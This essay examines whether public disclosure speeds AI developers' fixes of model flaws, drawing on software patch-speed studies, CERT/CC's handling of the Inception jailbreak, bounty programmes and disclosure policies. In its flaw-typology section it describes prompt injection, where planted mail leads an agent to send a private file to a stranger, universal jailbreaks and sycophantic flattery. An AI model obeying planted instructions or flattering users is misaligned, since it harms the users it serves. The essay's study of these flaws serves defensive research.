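# Does public disclosure make AI developers fix model flaws, as it does software vendors?

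## Flaws, disclosure and fixes in software and in AI models

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a company, and later the public, about a security weakness in its product. The software industry has had customs for this for about thirty years, and studies have found that vendors (companies that sell software) release patches sooner when a weakness is public or about to become public. AI developers, the companies that build or serve AI models, now receive reports of flaws too, such as a model giving out weapons instructions, leaking a user's emails, or working worse for one group of people than for another. It is still unclear whether public disclosure also makes AI developers fix flaws sooner.

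A buffer overflow occurs when a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. An attacker can sometimes use one to take over the machine. A vendor that learns of a buffer overflow in its program can fix it by correcting the faulty lines and releasing a new version with a new number. Anyone can then test the fix by running the old attack against the new version.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. On 6 March 2025 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that passes security reports from researchers to companies, told OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral AI and DeepSeek about two jailbreaks. Meta and X were told later. One of the two, which its finder had named Inception, worked on eight chatbots with almost the same wording. CERT/CC published the case on 25 April, fifty days after the first notices,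 much as it would have published a software vulnerability. But the entry, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), has no CVE number (the catalogue number that a software vulnerability normally gets) and lists no fixed version. CERT/CC rated the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own, and wrote that various companies had sent statements and changed their services. The only statement it printed came from DeepSeek, which called the report a "traditional jailbreak attack" and promised to keep improving its protections.

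iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item from December 2026, reports a researcher's claim that Inception worked again on Anthropic's model Claude, with the same prompts, after Anthropic had marked it "resolved". The claim comes secondhand from one person. Still, without a version number to test against, outsiders can hardly tell whether the fix failed, was lost when a newer model was introduced, or never had much effect.

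### The routine for software

Security researchers normally report a flaw to the company privately, then publish it after a fix or a deadline. They call this coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC describes its version roughly as follows.

1. A researcher reports the vulnerability to the vendor, or asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC for help.
2. The coordinator checks the report and decides whether to take it on. It turns down some valid reports, for instance because the severity is low.
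3. The coordinator contacts the vendor and sets an embargo, the agreed period between private notice and publication. The usual length is 45 days from the first attempt at contact.
4. The vendor develops and tests a patch and, where possible, passes it privately to other companies that build on its product.
5. The vendor or the coordinator assigns a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures.
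6. On the agreed date the parties publish advisories, which are notices that explain the problem and where to get the patch.

Users then have to install the patch, a step the vendor does not control. CERT/CC counts this deployment as a separate phase, because a patch only protects users once it is installed.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a vulnerability after 45 days whether or not a patch exists. It shortens the period when attackers are already using the vulnerability, and lengthens it when the fix requires changing a standard or a core part of an operating system. CERT/CC defends the rule by saying that, in its experience, people who find vulnerabilities and see no responsible channel tend to publish anyway to make the vendor act. Disclosure pressure is the added incentive to fix a flaw that publication, or the threat of it, gives a company, and a fixed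 date is a simple way to apply it.

The current official advice is *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. The agencies want vendors to answer researchers within a set time, such as two to three business days. They warn that a long embargo does not necessarily lower the risk, because an attacker may find the same weakness in the meantime. They also advise against silent fixes, which repair a vulnerability without mentioning it in the release notes, because users are much less likely to install an update if they haven't been told what it is for.

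The guide is only advisory, as *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on disclosure policy, pointed out. A deadline can speed up a fix only if the vendor has someone free to work on it. The same issue of the bulletin reported that Anthropic's Glasswing programme had found 6,202 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in more than a thousand open-source projects, and that some of the maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

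### What a served AI model consists of

An online chatbot has several components, and a developer can apply a fix to any of them, but the effort required varies widely.

The trained weights are at the bottom. They are the numbers (many billions in a large model) that turn an input text into an output. Training sets these numbers, and safety training adjusts them further in the same way to make the model more likely to decline certain requests. The weights contain no lines of code, so nobody can fix a flaw in them by correcting a faulty line.

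The system prompt is separate from the model's weights and consists of written instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation. The developer can edit it like any other text, and it need not be secret. Anthropic, for example, publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop people from getting Claude to reveal them.

Many developers also run safety classifiers, which are separate, smaller models that screen requests and answers and block those they classify as harmful. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained classifiers to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories, from plainly prohibited uses such as ransomware to plainly benign ones such as fixing a known bug. It also set them to block some requests that were probably harmless, as a margin of safety.

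The product layer around all this is mostly ordinary software. It includes the code for the app, the login, the stored conversations, and the tools that let a model open a web page or run a program. Developers also control who gets access and monitor for misuse after the fact.

Anthropic fixed a jailbreak of Fable 5 in one layer, by improving a classifier. Researchers at Amazon had found the jailbreak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that it got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to supply an exploit, meaning working attack code. By Anthropic's account, the improved classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and the service then passes the blocked request to another model, Opus 4.8. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened a different classifier, the one for biology, so that more harmless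 questions would get through. It rewrote the classifier's rules for what to allow, made new training data from them, and retrained the classifier.

This fix differed from the buffer overflow patch in two ways. First, users didn't have to install anything, because the developer changed its own servers and everyone got the new behaviour at once. (With open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the developer cannot change copies already taken.) Second, Anthropic reported its success against one specific technique as a percentage, whereas nobody describes a memory error as 99% corrected.

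### Why "flaw" and not "vulnerability"

The CVE programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system component that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality (by reading private information), integrity (by making unauthorised changes) or availability (by stopping the system from working).

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, found this too narrow for machine learning. One reason is that models are expected to make mistakes. A spam filter that lets one bad email through isn't broken, and even thousands of missed emails may need nothing more than the next scheduled retraining. A report that shows an easy, repeatable way past the filter is more serious. Most reports about a model therefore need statistical evidence, while a report about a program needs only one working demonstration. Cattell and colleagues allow exceptions for outputs so bad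 that a single instance is enough. The other reason is that many serious complaints about models involve no exploit. A hiring model can mark down older applicants without any data leak, interruption or tampering.

The catalogue also had few entries for machine-learning systems. In 2024 Cattell and colleagues counted two CVE numbers. One was for Proofpoint's email filter, which an outsider could in principle copy by collecting enough of its scores. A way around Cylance's malware detector received a public notice from CERT but no CVE number, and it is hard to see why the two cases were treated differently.

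They proposed the word "flaw" for any unexpected model behaviour that is "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". Intent means the purposes and uses the maker states, and scope means the limits of the model's intended operation, including what it is not for. The definition covers jailbreaks, bias and unreliability, whether or not an attacker is involved.

This definition lets the developer decide what counts as a flaw. A company that states its intent vaguely, or lists a weakness among the known limitations, has fewer flaws by definition. Cattell and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed three remedies: fuller model cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's uses and limits), a way to widen the scope when many people use a model in a way its developer did not foresee, and an independent panel to settle disputes. Without measures like these,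 "flaw" is best read broadly, as any behaviour outside what the developer intended or promised.

### Four kinds of flaw

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary coding errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has had at least two with CVE numbers, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852. Penligent, a security company, attributes them to how the tool loaded projects and handled credentials, and distinguishes them from the Fable 5 jailbreak, which concerned the model and its classifiers. OpenAI handles coding errors much as a software vendor does. Its security team checks the report, OpenAI and the reporter keep the flaw confidential while the team works on a fix, and then they agree on a disclosure date.

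A code bug in an AI product is a software vulnerability, so the evidence from software applies to it directly. A recent case offers weak evidence that disclosure prompts fixes in AI products too. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported on bugs that the firm Alt Security had found in software built around the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The firm said that all five vulnerabilities it had identified publicly had fixes, while many of the dozens it had reported privately did not yet have them. Publicity may have prompted the fixes, but researchers commonly hold back publication until a patch exists. If Alt Security did so, the public bugs would be the fixed ones even if publicity had no effect.

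The dispute is about everything else: prompt injection, jailbreaks, and failures that need no attacker.

Prompt injection mainly concerns agents, which are models that use tools to do things such as read mail or browse the web. An attacker plants text where an agent will find it, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. For example, a user could ask for a summary of the morning's mail, and a planted message could make the agent send a private file to a stranger. The victim is the user, who has done nothing unusual. OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty programme in March 2026 for safety and abuse problems that matter "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". According to Fixed Intel's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme covers prompt injection by third parties in products such as the Atlas browser and the agents Codex and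 Operator, and pays up to $7,500. These problems can overlap with ordinary bugs. CVE-2023-29374, the other of the two numbers that Cattell and colleagues counted, covers a case in which an attacker used a language model to run code on someone else's machine.

In a jailbreak such as Inception, the user tries to get round the model's rules, and any harm falls on third parties. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of forbidden requests, and they are not rare. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, noted that the UK's AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of testing in April 2026.

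The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on factors outside the model. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks adds up four scores: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. On the last of these, a technique gets the maximum score if it is already public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publication alone can therefore raise a jailbreak's severity, unless the jailbreak lets attackers do nothing they could not already do, in which case Anthropic stops scoring and treats the report as informational. The scale comes close to making disclosure a formal source of pressure on the developer, but it is only a draft, and a higher score does not necessarily lead to a faster fix.

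Finally, some failures, such as sycophancy and bias, occur without an attacker. A sycophantic model tends to agree with and flatter its user. For example, a chatbot praises a poor business plan because its training rewarded answers that people liked. For bias, Cattell and colleagues give the example of a model that passes an independent audit after its developer describes it as free of demographic bias, but then turns out to be biased against a group the auditor never examined. The developer may doubt such a report in good faith, since whoever compiled it may have picked unrepresentative examples. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that people who report flaws in a model's output also state how often the bad output appears. They add that when developers include AI systems in their bounty programmes, they often accept only reports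 of security flaws, which excludes most reports of this sort. Publishing such a report also doesn't help attackers, so any pressure on the developer has to come from customers, the press, the courts or regulators.

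## What software studies found about disclosure and patch speed

A software vendor that learns of a vulnerability must decide when to release a patch. Waiting leaves customers exposed for longer, but a faster patch costs more because the vendor must pull programmers off other work, test in a hurry and perhaps release outside its normal schedule. Arora, Telang and Xu modelled this choice in 2004, and their model gives a reason to expect publicity to speed up patches.

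### The vendor's choice of a patch date

Telang and Wattal (2005), in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, give the vendor's cost in one line:

cost to the vendor = cost of the patch + λ × customers' losses

Customers' losses include the damage from attacks and the work of installing the patch. Lambda (λ) is the share of those losses that the vendor bears through lost sales, a damaged reputation or, if the law ever imposed it, liability. This share depends on how willing customers are to punish the vendor, how competitive the market is, and the type of vulnerability. It is normally well below one because software licences limit what a vendor owes its customers.

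Now let C(t) be the cost of having the patch ready on day t, and L(t) the losses customers suffer if it arrives on day t. The vendor's cheapest date, t*, is the one where

−C′(t*) = λ × L′(t*)

The left side is what the vendor saves by waiting one more day. The right side is the vendor's share of what customers lose on that day. Before t* the saving is larger, so the vendor waits, and after t* each further day costs more than it saves. (This assumes that the saving from each extra day shrinks over time and that customers' daily losses don't.)

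While a vulnerability is secret, customers lose money only if an attacker has found it independently. Once it is public, every attacker can read about it, so customers' daily losses jump and the cheapest date to release a patch comes earlier.

As an invented example, suppose a patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the vendor takes, so a patch on day 60 costs $60,000 and one on day 30 costs $120,000. Until the patch comes out, customers lose $10,000 a day while the vulnerability is secret and $40,000 a day once it is public. The vendor bears a tenth of these losses.

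| Publication | Vendor's cheapest patch date | Customers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or after day 60 | Day 60 | $600,000 |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $450,000 |
| Day 20 | Day 30 | $600,000 |
| Day 0 | Day 30 | $1,200,000 |

If the deadline falls between day 30 and day 60, the vendor releases the patch on that day. It misses any earlier deadline, and a later one doesn't change when it releases. Immediate publication halves the time to patch but doubles customers' losses, because attackers have thirty days to exploit a known vulnerability before a patch exists. The added losses are the case for an embargo, and also a reason to judge a disclosure policy by more than patch speed.

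The result depends heavily on λ, the share of customers' losses that the vendor bears. A vendor that bore all of those losses would patch on about day 19 without any publicity. If it bore none, publicity would not change the patch date, however much it harmed customers.

### Arora and colleagues' estimate

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006) examined whether vendors behave this way. It combined records from CERT/CC with those from SecurityFocus, a company that published vulnerability reports, to measure how quickly vendors patch in general and how much quicker they are after someone has published the vulnerability without a patch.

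Researchers measure patch speed with a survival model, a method from medical statistics. It estimates the chance that a patch arrives on a given day if none has arrived yet. They use it instead of a simple average because some vulnerabilities still have no patch when a study ends, and leaving those out would make slow vendors look fast. In a survival model, a vulnerability with no patch after 200 days counts as one that lasted at least 200 days. The model can also account for vulnerabilities that start out private and become public during the study.

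Arora and colleagues reported that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch a still-unfixed flaw on any given day (a hazard ratio of 2.37). They also estimated that instant disclosure, meaning publication with no embargo, brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), puts the rise in the daily chance of a patch at "nearly two and a half times" in its abstract, which gives no figure in days. This appears to be the earlier estimate of 2.37, rounded. A rise *by* two and a half times would strictly mean a ratio of 3.5, but the phrasing is probably loose. The researchers also repeated the analysis on a second, publicly available data set and got consistent results.

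Suppose an unpatched vulnerability has a constant 2% chance of being patched each day. Half of such vulnerabilities will have a patch by day 35. A hazard ratio of 2.37 raises the daily chance to 4.74%, so half will have a patch by day 15. The median wait falls by about 20 days. The average wait falls further, from 50 days to 21, because it includes a few very slow patches, and those shorten the most.

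That is a reduction of 29 days, the same as in the 2006 abstract. The match depends on choosing 2%, and real vendors don't patch at a constant rate, but it shows that the two published figures are consistent. In the example, 84% of the vulnerabilities have a patch by day 90 without disclosure and 99% with it, so disclosure mainly changes how soon they are patched.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched severe vulnerabilities sooner than mild ones, and that open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones. Vendors responded faster to vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors found its analysis useful.

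Another possible explanation is that CERT/CC turns down some reports, so those it accepts may be clearer or more urgent in ways that a severity score misses. Either way, patch speed seems to depend on how a report reaches the vendor as well as on whether it becomes public. A vendor that gets a checked report with a disclosure date from a coordinator it knows has less to do before it can start on a patch than one that finds a post on a mailing list.

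### Doubts about the estimate

The people who found the vulnerabilities chose which to publish and when, so the public and private groups were not randomly assigned, and the reasons for those choices may be related to patch speed. If a researcher publishes because the vendor has ignored their emails, the public group gains a slow vendor and disclosure looks less effective than it is. Disclosure looks more effective than it is when a researcher publishes because attacks have already started, since the vendor would have hurried anyway. Controlling for severity removes only part of this bias.

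*Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, used data released by Arora and colleagues to plot how long vulnerabilities lasted. Public vulnerabilities lasted longer than private ones, the opposite of what one would expect if disclosure pressured vendors to patch faster.

The blogger's explanation was that people tend to report dangerous vulnerabilities privately and vendors deal with those first, so the private group would get faster patches. To check this, the blogger fitted a Cox regression, a common type of survival model, that adjusted for severity, year, vendor size and whether the software was open source. It covered 2,242 records and 2,081 patches. The blogger then averaged over years and severities, with some admitted "hand waving", and concluded that private vulnerabilities took 35% longer to patch than public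 ones, which would support the popular belief.

That conclusion appears to be backwards. In a Cox regression, a positive coefficient means that patches come sooner, and the averaged coefficient for private reporting is positive (about 0.3). The coefficients for open-source software and severity confirm this direction, since they are also positive and Arora and colleagues found that both go with faster patches. On the usual reading, vendors patched private vulnerabilities at about 1.35 times the daily rate of public ones, so severity doesn't account for the pattern in the raw curves.

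The average also hides a large change from year to year. Putting the mean severity into the blogger's coefficients gives these ratios of the private patch rate to the public one:

| Year | Private rate ÷ public rate |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 2.8 |
| 2002 | 1.4 |
| 2003 | 0.7 |

By 2003, then, vendors were patching public vulnerabilities faster than private ones. The effect of publicity on vendors is unlikely to have reversed within three years, so the regression more likely reflects something else, such as a change in which vulnerabilities people kept private. The blogger called the model's overall quality "very poor", and a later version fitted only somewhat better.

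How much this damages the original study is unclear. The blogger says the data came from the US National Vulnerability Database, while the study's main data came from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. The blogger may have been working with the study's second data set, which Arora and colleagues used as a check. If so, the criticism weakens the check but doesn't affect the main estimate. At the least, the size of the effect, and possibly its direction, depends on how the analyst sets up the model. The figure of 2.37 is therefore best treated as one estimate from one period.

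Another problem is that the blogger's data run from 2001 to 2003, when many vendors had no fixed schedule for security patches and few paid outsiders to report flaws. A vendor that already patches every month has less room to speed up.

### What a published vulnerability costs the vendor

In the cost model, publicity works only if some of the customers' losses reach the vendor. Telang and Wattal used share prices to test this condition separately from patch times. They searched newspapers and industry sources such as CERT and found about 146 vulnerability announcements, covering 18 publicly traded vendors over more than five years. They then ran an event study, which compares a share's return on the day of some news with the return predicted from the market's movement.

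There was some reason to expect disclosure to have no effect. Licences shielded vendors from liability, customers assumed software has bugs, and many announcements came with a patch. Popular products also attract more attackers and more reports, so a long list of vulnerabilities can be a sign of success.

On average, a vendor lost about 0.63% of its market value, or $0.86 billion, on the day a vulnerability was announced. Those figures imply an average market value of about $137 billion, so the dollar amount mostly describes very large companies. The loss was greater for severe vulnerabilities but did not depend on whether the vendor or an outsider had found the problem.

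The most relevant result for patch speed is that a vendor with no patch ready on the day of disclosure lost about a further 0.8%. A vendor that knows the publication date can avoid that extra loss by finishing the patch in time, as the cost model predicts it will when the deadline is well chosen. But part of the 0.8% may have another cause. A vulnerability often becomes public without a patch because attackers are already using it or because it is hard to fix, and investors would dislike either.

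Telang and Wattal also collected examples of how vendors incur these losses. Nearly eight million people downloaded the Firefox browser between September and November 2004, while *The Wall Street Journal* was reporting that Microsoft was losing users because of flaws in Internet Explorer. Competitors had noticed these losses too. One security company issued an alert about a rival's firewall on the day the rival usually held its annual investor conference in the US.

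A fall in the share price shows that investors expect a cost, but it doesn't show that this makes managers patch sooner. The effect on share prices may also have faded since 2005. Willis (2025) justified a change to the disclosure rules of Google's Project Zero partly by saying that the existence of vulnerabilities in software is now "neither surprising nor alarming". If investors agree, a routine announcement probably moves the price less than it used to, and vendors feel less pressure from investors.

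The law can also add to the vendor's share of the losses. For *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (2012), Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues built their own survival model with data from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's Computer Emergency Readiness Team and vendors' websites. They found that vendors patched faster under legislative pressure, and concluded that regulation could be a useful way to influence vendors. This study was also observational, so the vendors or products subject to the laws may have differed from the rest in other ways.

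Temizkan and colleagues also found that vendors were quicker to patch vulnerabilities that mainly threatened confidentiality or integrity than those that mainly threatened availability. This fits Telang and Wattal's share-price finding that a vulnerability that could expose confidential data cost the vendor about 0.75% more of its market value than one that could not. The two studies used different methods, and neither result depends on who chose to publish what, so together they support the cost model in a way that the disputed comparison of public and private vulnerabilities can't.

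### Deadlines in practice

Around 2010, several organisations that find vulnerabilities began announcing fixed disclosure deadlines like CERT/CC's. In *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011) examined deadlines from Rapid7, Google's security team and the Zero Day Initiative, ranging from 45 to 182 days. Based on indirect evidence, they thought the 45-day and 60-day deadlines might not be practical. In the cost model, these deadlines might fall so early that vendors would miss them.

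The best-documented record since then comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software, including Google's own. Each report it sends includes a notice that the vendor has 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor meets that deadline, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Otherwise, it publishes them on day 90.

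Between 2019 and 2021, the team reported 376 vulnerabilities on these 90-day terms. Vendors fixed 351, declined to fix 14 and left 11 open. The average fix took 61 days (Schoen, 2022), and vendors missed both the deadline and a 14-day grace period in about 5% of cases. Apple and Microsoft made 22 of the 34 fixes that arrived during a grace period.

Vendors also got faster at patching. SoS-VO's *Vulnerabilities Found by Google Researchers in 2021 Got Patched* lists average patch times of 67 days in 2019, 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. According to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *Vendors are Fixing Security Flaws Faster*, the average had been about 80 days three years earlier, and only one vulnerability missed its deadline in 2021.

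These figures don't prove that deadlines work, though they are often taken as proof, because every vendor in the sample faced the same deadline and there is no group without one to compare them with. The uniform deadline does avoid one problem in the older study, since nobody chose which vulnerabilities to threaten with publication. But the deadline stayed at 90 days throughout, so it can't by itself explain why the average fell after 2019. Schoen suspected that vendors had been learning good practice from each other. He also warned, in remarks PortSwigger reported, that his team's reports may be outliers. Vendors might act faster on them because of "a tangible risk of public disclosure" and because Project Zero has a reputation for reliable reports. The second reason resembles the CERT/CC effect that Arora and colleagues found.

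In July 2025 Project Zero began announcing each report within about a week of telling the vendor. It publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires, but holds back all technical details. Willis explained that the change was aimed mainly at companies further down the supply chain, rather than at the vendor that writes the patch. A chip maker may fix its driver, for example, and a phone maker may then take months to put the fix into its phones. Early notice lets the phone maker know that a fix may be coming. Willis conceded that vendors with nobody downstream might get unwelcome attention for problems that only they could fix, but said that such vendors accounted for a minority of the team's reports.

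The new rule also produced a public record of individual fix times. By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list for vulnerabilities reported that year had 57 fixed entries, with a median fix time of 42 days. That median understates how long fixes take, because another 44 reports were still open and within their deadlines, and the slow ones will raise it. The 46 vulnerabilities whose 90 days had already run out are a fairer sample. Vendors had fixed 37 of those in time and three a few days late, while six remained unfixed.

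Fix times varied widely under the same deadline. The maintainers of FreeType, a small open-source library that draws fonts, fixed four reported flaws within four days each. The Linux kernel's developers took between 7 and 31 days. Oracle fixed five vulnerabilities in its VirtualBox program on a single day, 36 days after getting the reports. Nine of the ten fixes from Samsung's phone and chip divisions took between 64 and 94 days, and most arrived in batches.

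A 90-day deadline can hardly have hurried the FreeType maintainers, who would presumably have been just as quick without it, but it may well have hurried Samsung. This roughly fits the cost model, which predicts that a deadline affects only vendors that would otherwise have taken longer. However, release calendars could produce much the same pattern, and the list has no vendors without a deadline to compare them with.

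Five of the six overdue vulnerabilities were in Google's own Android and Pixel products. Project Zero had reported two of them on 17 March, with deadlines in June, and they were still unfixed in November, 231 days after the report. A large company can evidently leave a vulnerability unfixed for months after a deadline set by its own researchers.

The list also has a column for the first date a user's device is known to have received the fix, but the entry is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 fixes. Most of the evidence on disclosure and speed, from Arora and colleagues onwards, likewise covers only when the vendor releases a patch, not when customers install it.

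## The argument for expecting the same of AI developers

The vendors that Arora and colleagues studied could fix a program and release a new version. Anyone who expects AI developers to respond to publicity in the same way has to assume that a model is similar enough to a program in several respects. This argument has six premises.

1. The developer accepts the report as a flaw it should fix.
2. Publication makes inaction costlier for the developer.
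3. A fix exists, and more effort brings it forward.
4. The fix closes the flaw.
5. Outsiders can tell whether and when the developer fixed it.
6. Notice reaches everyone who must act.

All six more or less hold for a buffer overflow in a widely used program, but each is open to doubt for AI models. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI companies' disclosure policies, treats it as an open question whether AI vulnerabilities differ from ordinary software flaws.

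In the cost model for software, the vendor picks the date t that minimises C(t) + λL(t), where C(t) is the cost of the patch, L(t) is customers' losses, and λ is the vendor's share of those losses. The losses grow by L′(t) a day. Each premise supplies part of this model.

| Premise | Part of the cost model | Result if the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| The developer accepts the flaw | t, the date the company chooses | The developer never picks a date |
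| Publication makes inaction costlier | λ × L′(t), which has to rise on publication | Publicity doesn't change the date |
| A fix exists, and effort brings it forward | C(t), which has to be finite and fall as t grows | Pressure gets no response, or only a gesture |
| The fix closes the flaw | L(t), which has to stop growing once the fix is out | The response is cosmetic |
| Outsiders can see the fix | λ, which depends on customers noticing a delay | Nobody can date the response |
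| Notice reaches everyone | A separate C, λ and t for each company | The flaw stays open at companies that never heard of it |

Developers also have less reason to hurry when a fix closes only part of a flaw. In the earlier invented software example, the cheapest day for the vendor to patch a public vulnerability was day 30. If the patch ended only half of customers' losses, each day's delay would cost the vendor half as much, and the cheapest day would move to about day 42.

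Customers and journalists can punish a slow developer only if they can see that it is slow. If they can't tell whether the developer has really fixed a flaw, it can repair its reputation just by announcing a fix. Its easiest course may then be to block the published example and leave the underlying weakness alone.

### The case for the analogy

Longpre and Appel base their argument on the fact that a company can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. They say that many researchers who find flaws in AI systems report them to nobody, or tell only one developer when other developers' models have the same flaw. Without regular reports, they argue, developers will miss important flaws and take longer to resolve them. They propose a coordination centre modelled on those used for software. It would send each report to the affected developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and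 later to the public. For sensitive flaws, it would set the embargo and handle requests for more time. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar scheme in which a company could subscribe to reports by tag. Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3".

Part of the system for disclosing AI flaws now exists. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that researchers at several American universities released in 2026, sends reports into CERT/CC's process for handling software vulnerabilities. The accompanying paper, *FLARE-AI* (2026), acknowledges that the existing system lacks precedents for many machine-learning cases.

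Much of this argument, though, concerns information rather than the pressure of public disclosure. A private report can speed up a fix simply because the developer learns of the flaw, even if publication would have no further effect.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, come closer to an argument about pressure. Barton-Cooper has found serious jailbreaks in several families of models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release. They say that once companies learn about a jailbreak "they can usually implement a fix", and that some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. On this view, developers lack a reason to hurry. Even FAR.AI, which has personal contacts at many of these companies, finds that they listen but dispute the severity of its findings, set their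 own timetables and don't guarantee that they will act. If that is right, publicity should work well on AI developers, because they can fix jailbreaks but are under little pressure to do it soon.

They propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo, help the researcher publish afterwards, and release figures on how long fixes take for each model. Those figures would let outsiders compare developers, which they can't do now.

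Research by one of the pair complicates the case. It found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple techniques that were already public. If a developer can block whole classes of these at once, the number may not matter much. But if it has to block them one at a time, an attacker who loses one still has many others, so each fix prevents little harm.

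### Developers' doubts

Google excludes jailbreaks from the AI vulnerability reward programme it launched in October 2025. In a statement quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company said it didn't think such a programme was "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) gave a technical reason in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*. They want users to report harmful content through each product's feedback function because it records details, such as the model version and the user's context, that Google's safety teams need for diagnosis and for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

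Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the new programme, make a similar distinction. A security loophole requires a fix, but an abuse risk is often inherent to a useful feature, so the company should usually keep the feature and limit its exploitation at scale. On this view, a jailbreak report is one observation of a model's general tendencies. A deadline for fixing that one example would make little sense, because the remedy is to train the whole model better.

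Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback tools and found them unsuitable for reporting serious jailbreaks. A user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no acknowledgement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute Google's claim that fixes need long-term work. The two sides may have different fixes in mind. Retraining a model's weights may well be slow, but Anthropic had a new safety classifier ready for the Fable 5 jailbreak within three weeks. If a developer can meet disclosure deadlines with a classifier, Google's claim is a weaker argument against them.

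Anthropic itself has doubts about the comparison. It wrote in a footnote to its June 2026 announcement of that classifier that "in general, software vulnerabilities are more straightforwardly discovered and patched than LLM jailbreaks" (an LLM is a large language model). Anthropic also thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Under its draft severity scale, assessors can raise a score when a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

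The remark is plausible, even though a developer has an interest in keeping expectations low. But it doesn't defeat the inference from software vendors to AI developers. In the cost model, a more expensive fix takes longer whether or not the flaw is public, and disclosure still makes it arrive sooner. The inference is doubtful if extra effort achieves nothing, or if the fix doesn't last.

Software flaws also vary widely. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* says that some are hard to find but easy to patch, such as those in standard cloud applications, where the operator can deploy an update quickly. The developer of a served model can also deliver updates quickly. Anthropic compares typical cases, and some jailbreaks may be easier to fix than some software vulnerabilities.

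### Speed and net benefit

Disclosure could make developers fix flaws sooner and still do more harm than good, as immediate publication did in the invented software example. People often confuse the question of whether disclosure speeds up fixes with the question of whether it is beneficial overall.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, considered whether disclosure has a net benefit. In February 2019, OpenAI had held back the larger versions of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision borrowed arguments from software security, for example that knowing about an attack helps people prepare defences. Shevlane and Dafoe thought these arguments might not carry over to AI.

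Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain a lot if they didn't know of the problem, an effective solution exists, and they can distribute it easily. By these criteria, disclosing software vulnerabilities tends to favor defenders. Attackers can often find the vulnerabilities independently, and vendors can often write a patch within weeks that fully removes the problem, then distribute it over the internet.

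Disclosure works badly for physical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, and the only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected much AI misuse to resemble the locks, because it exploits ordinary social habits. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, and nobody can send out a patch for that habit. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but using it could mean monitoring calls and wrongly flagging genuine ones. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

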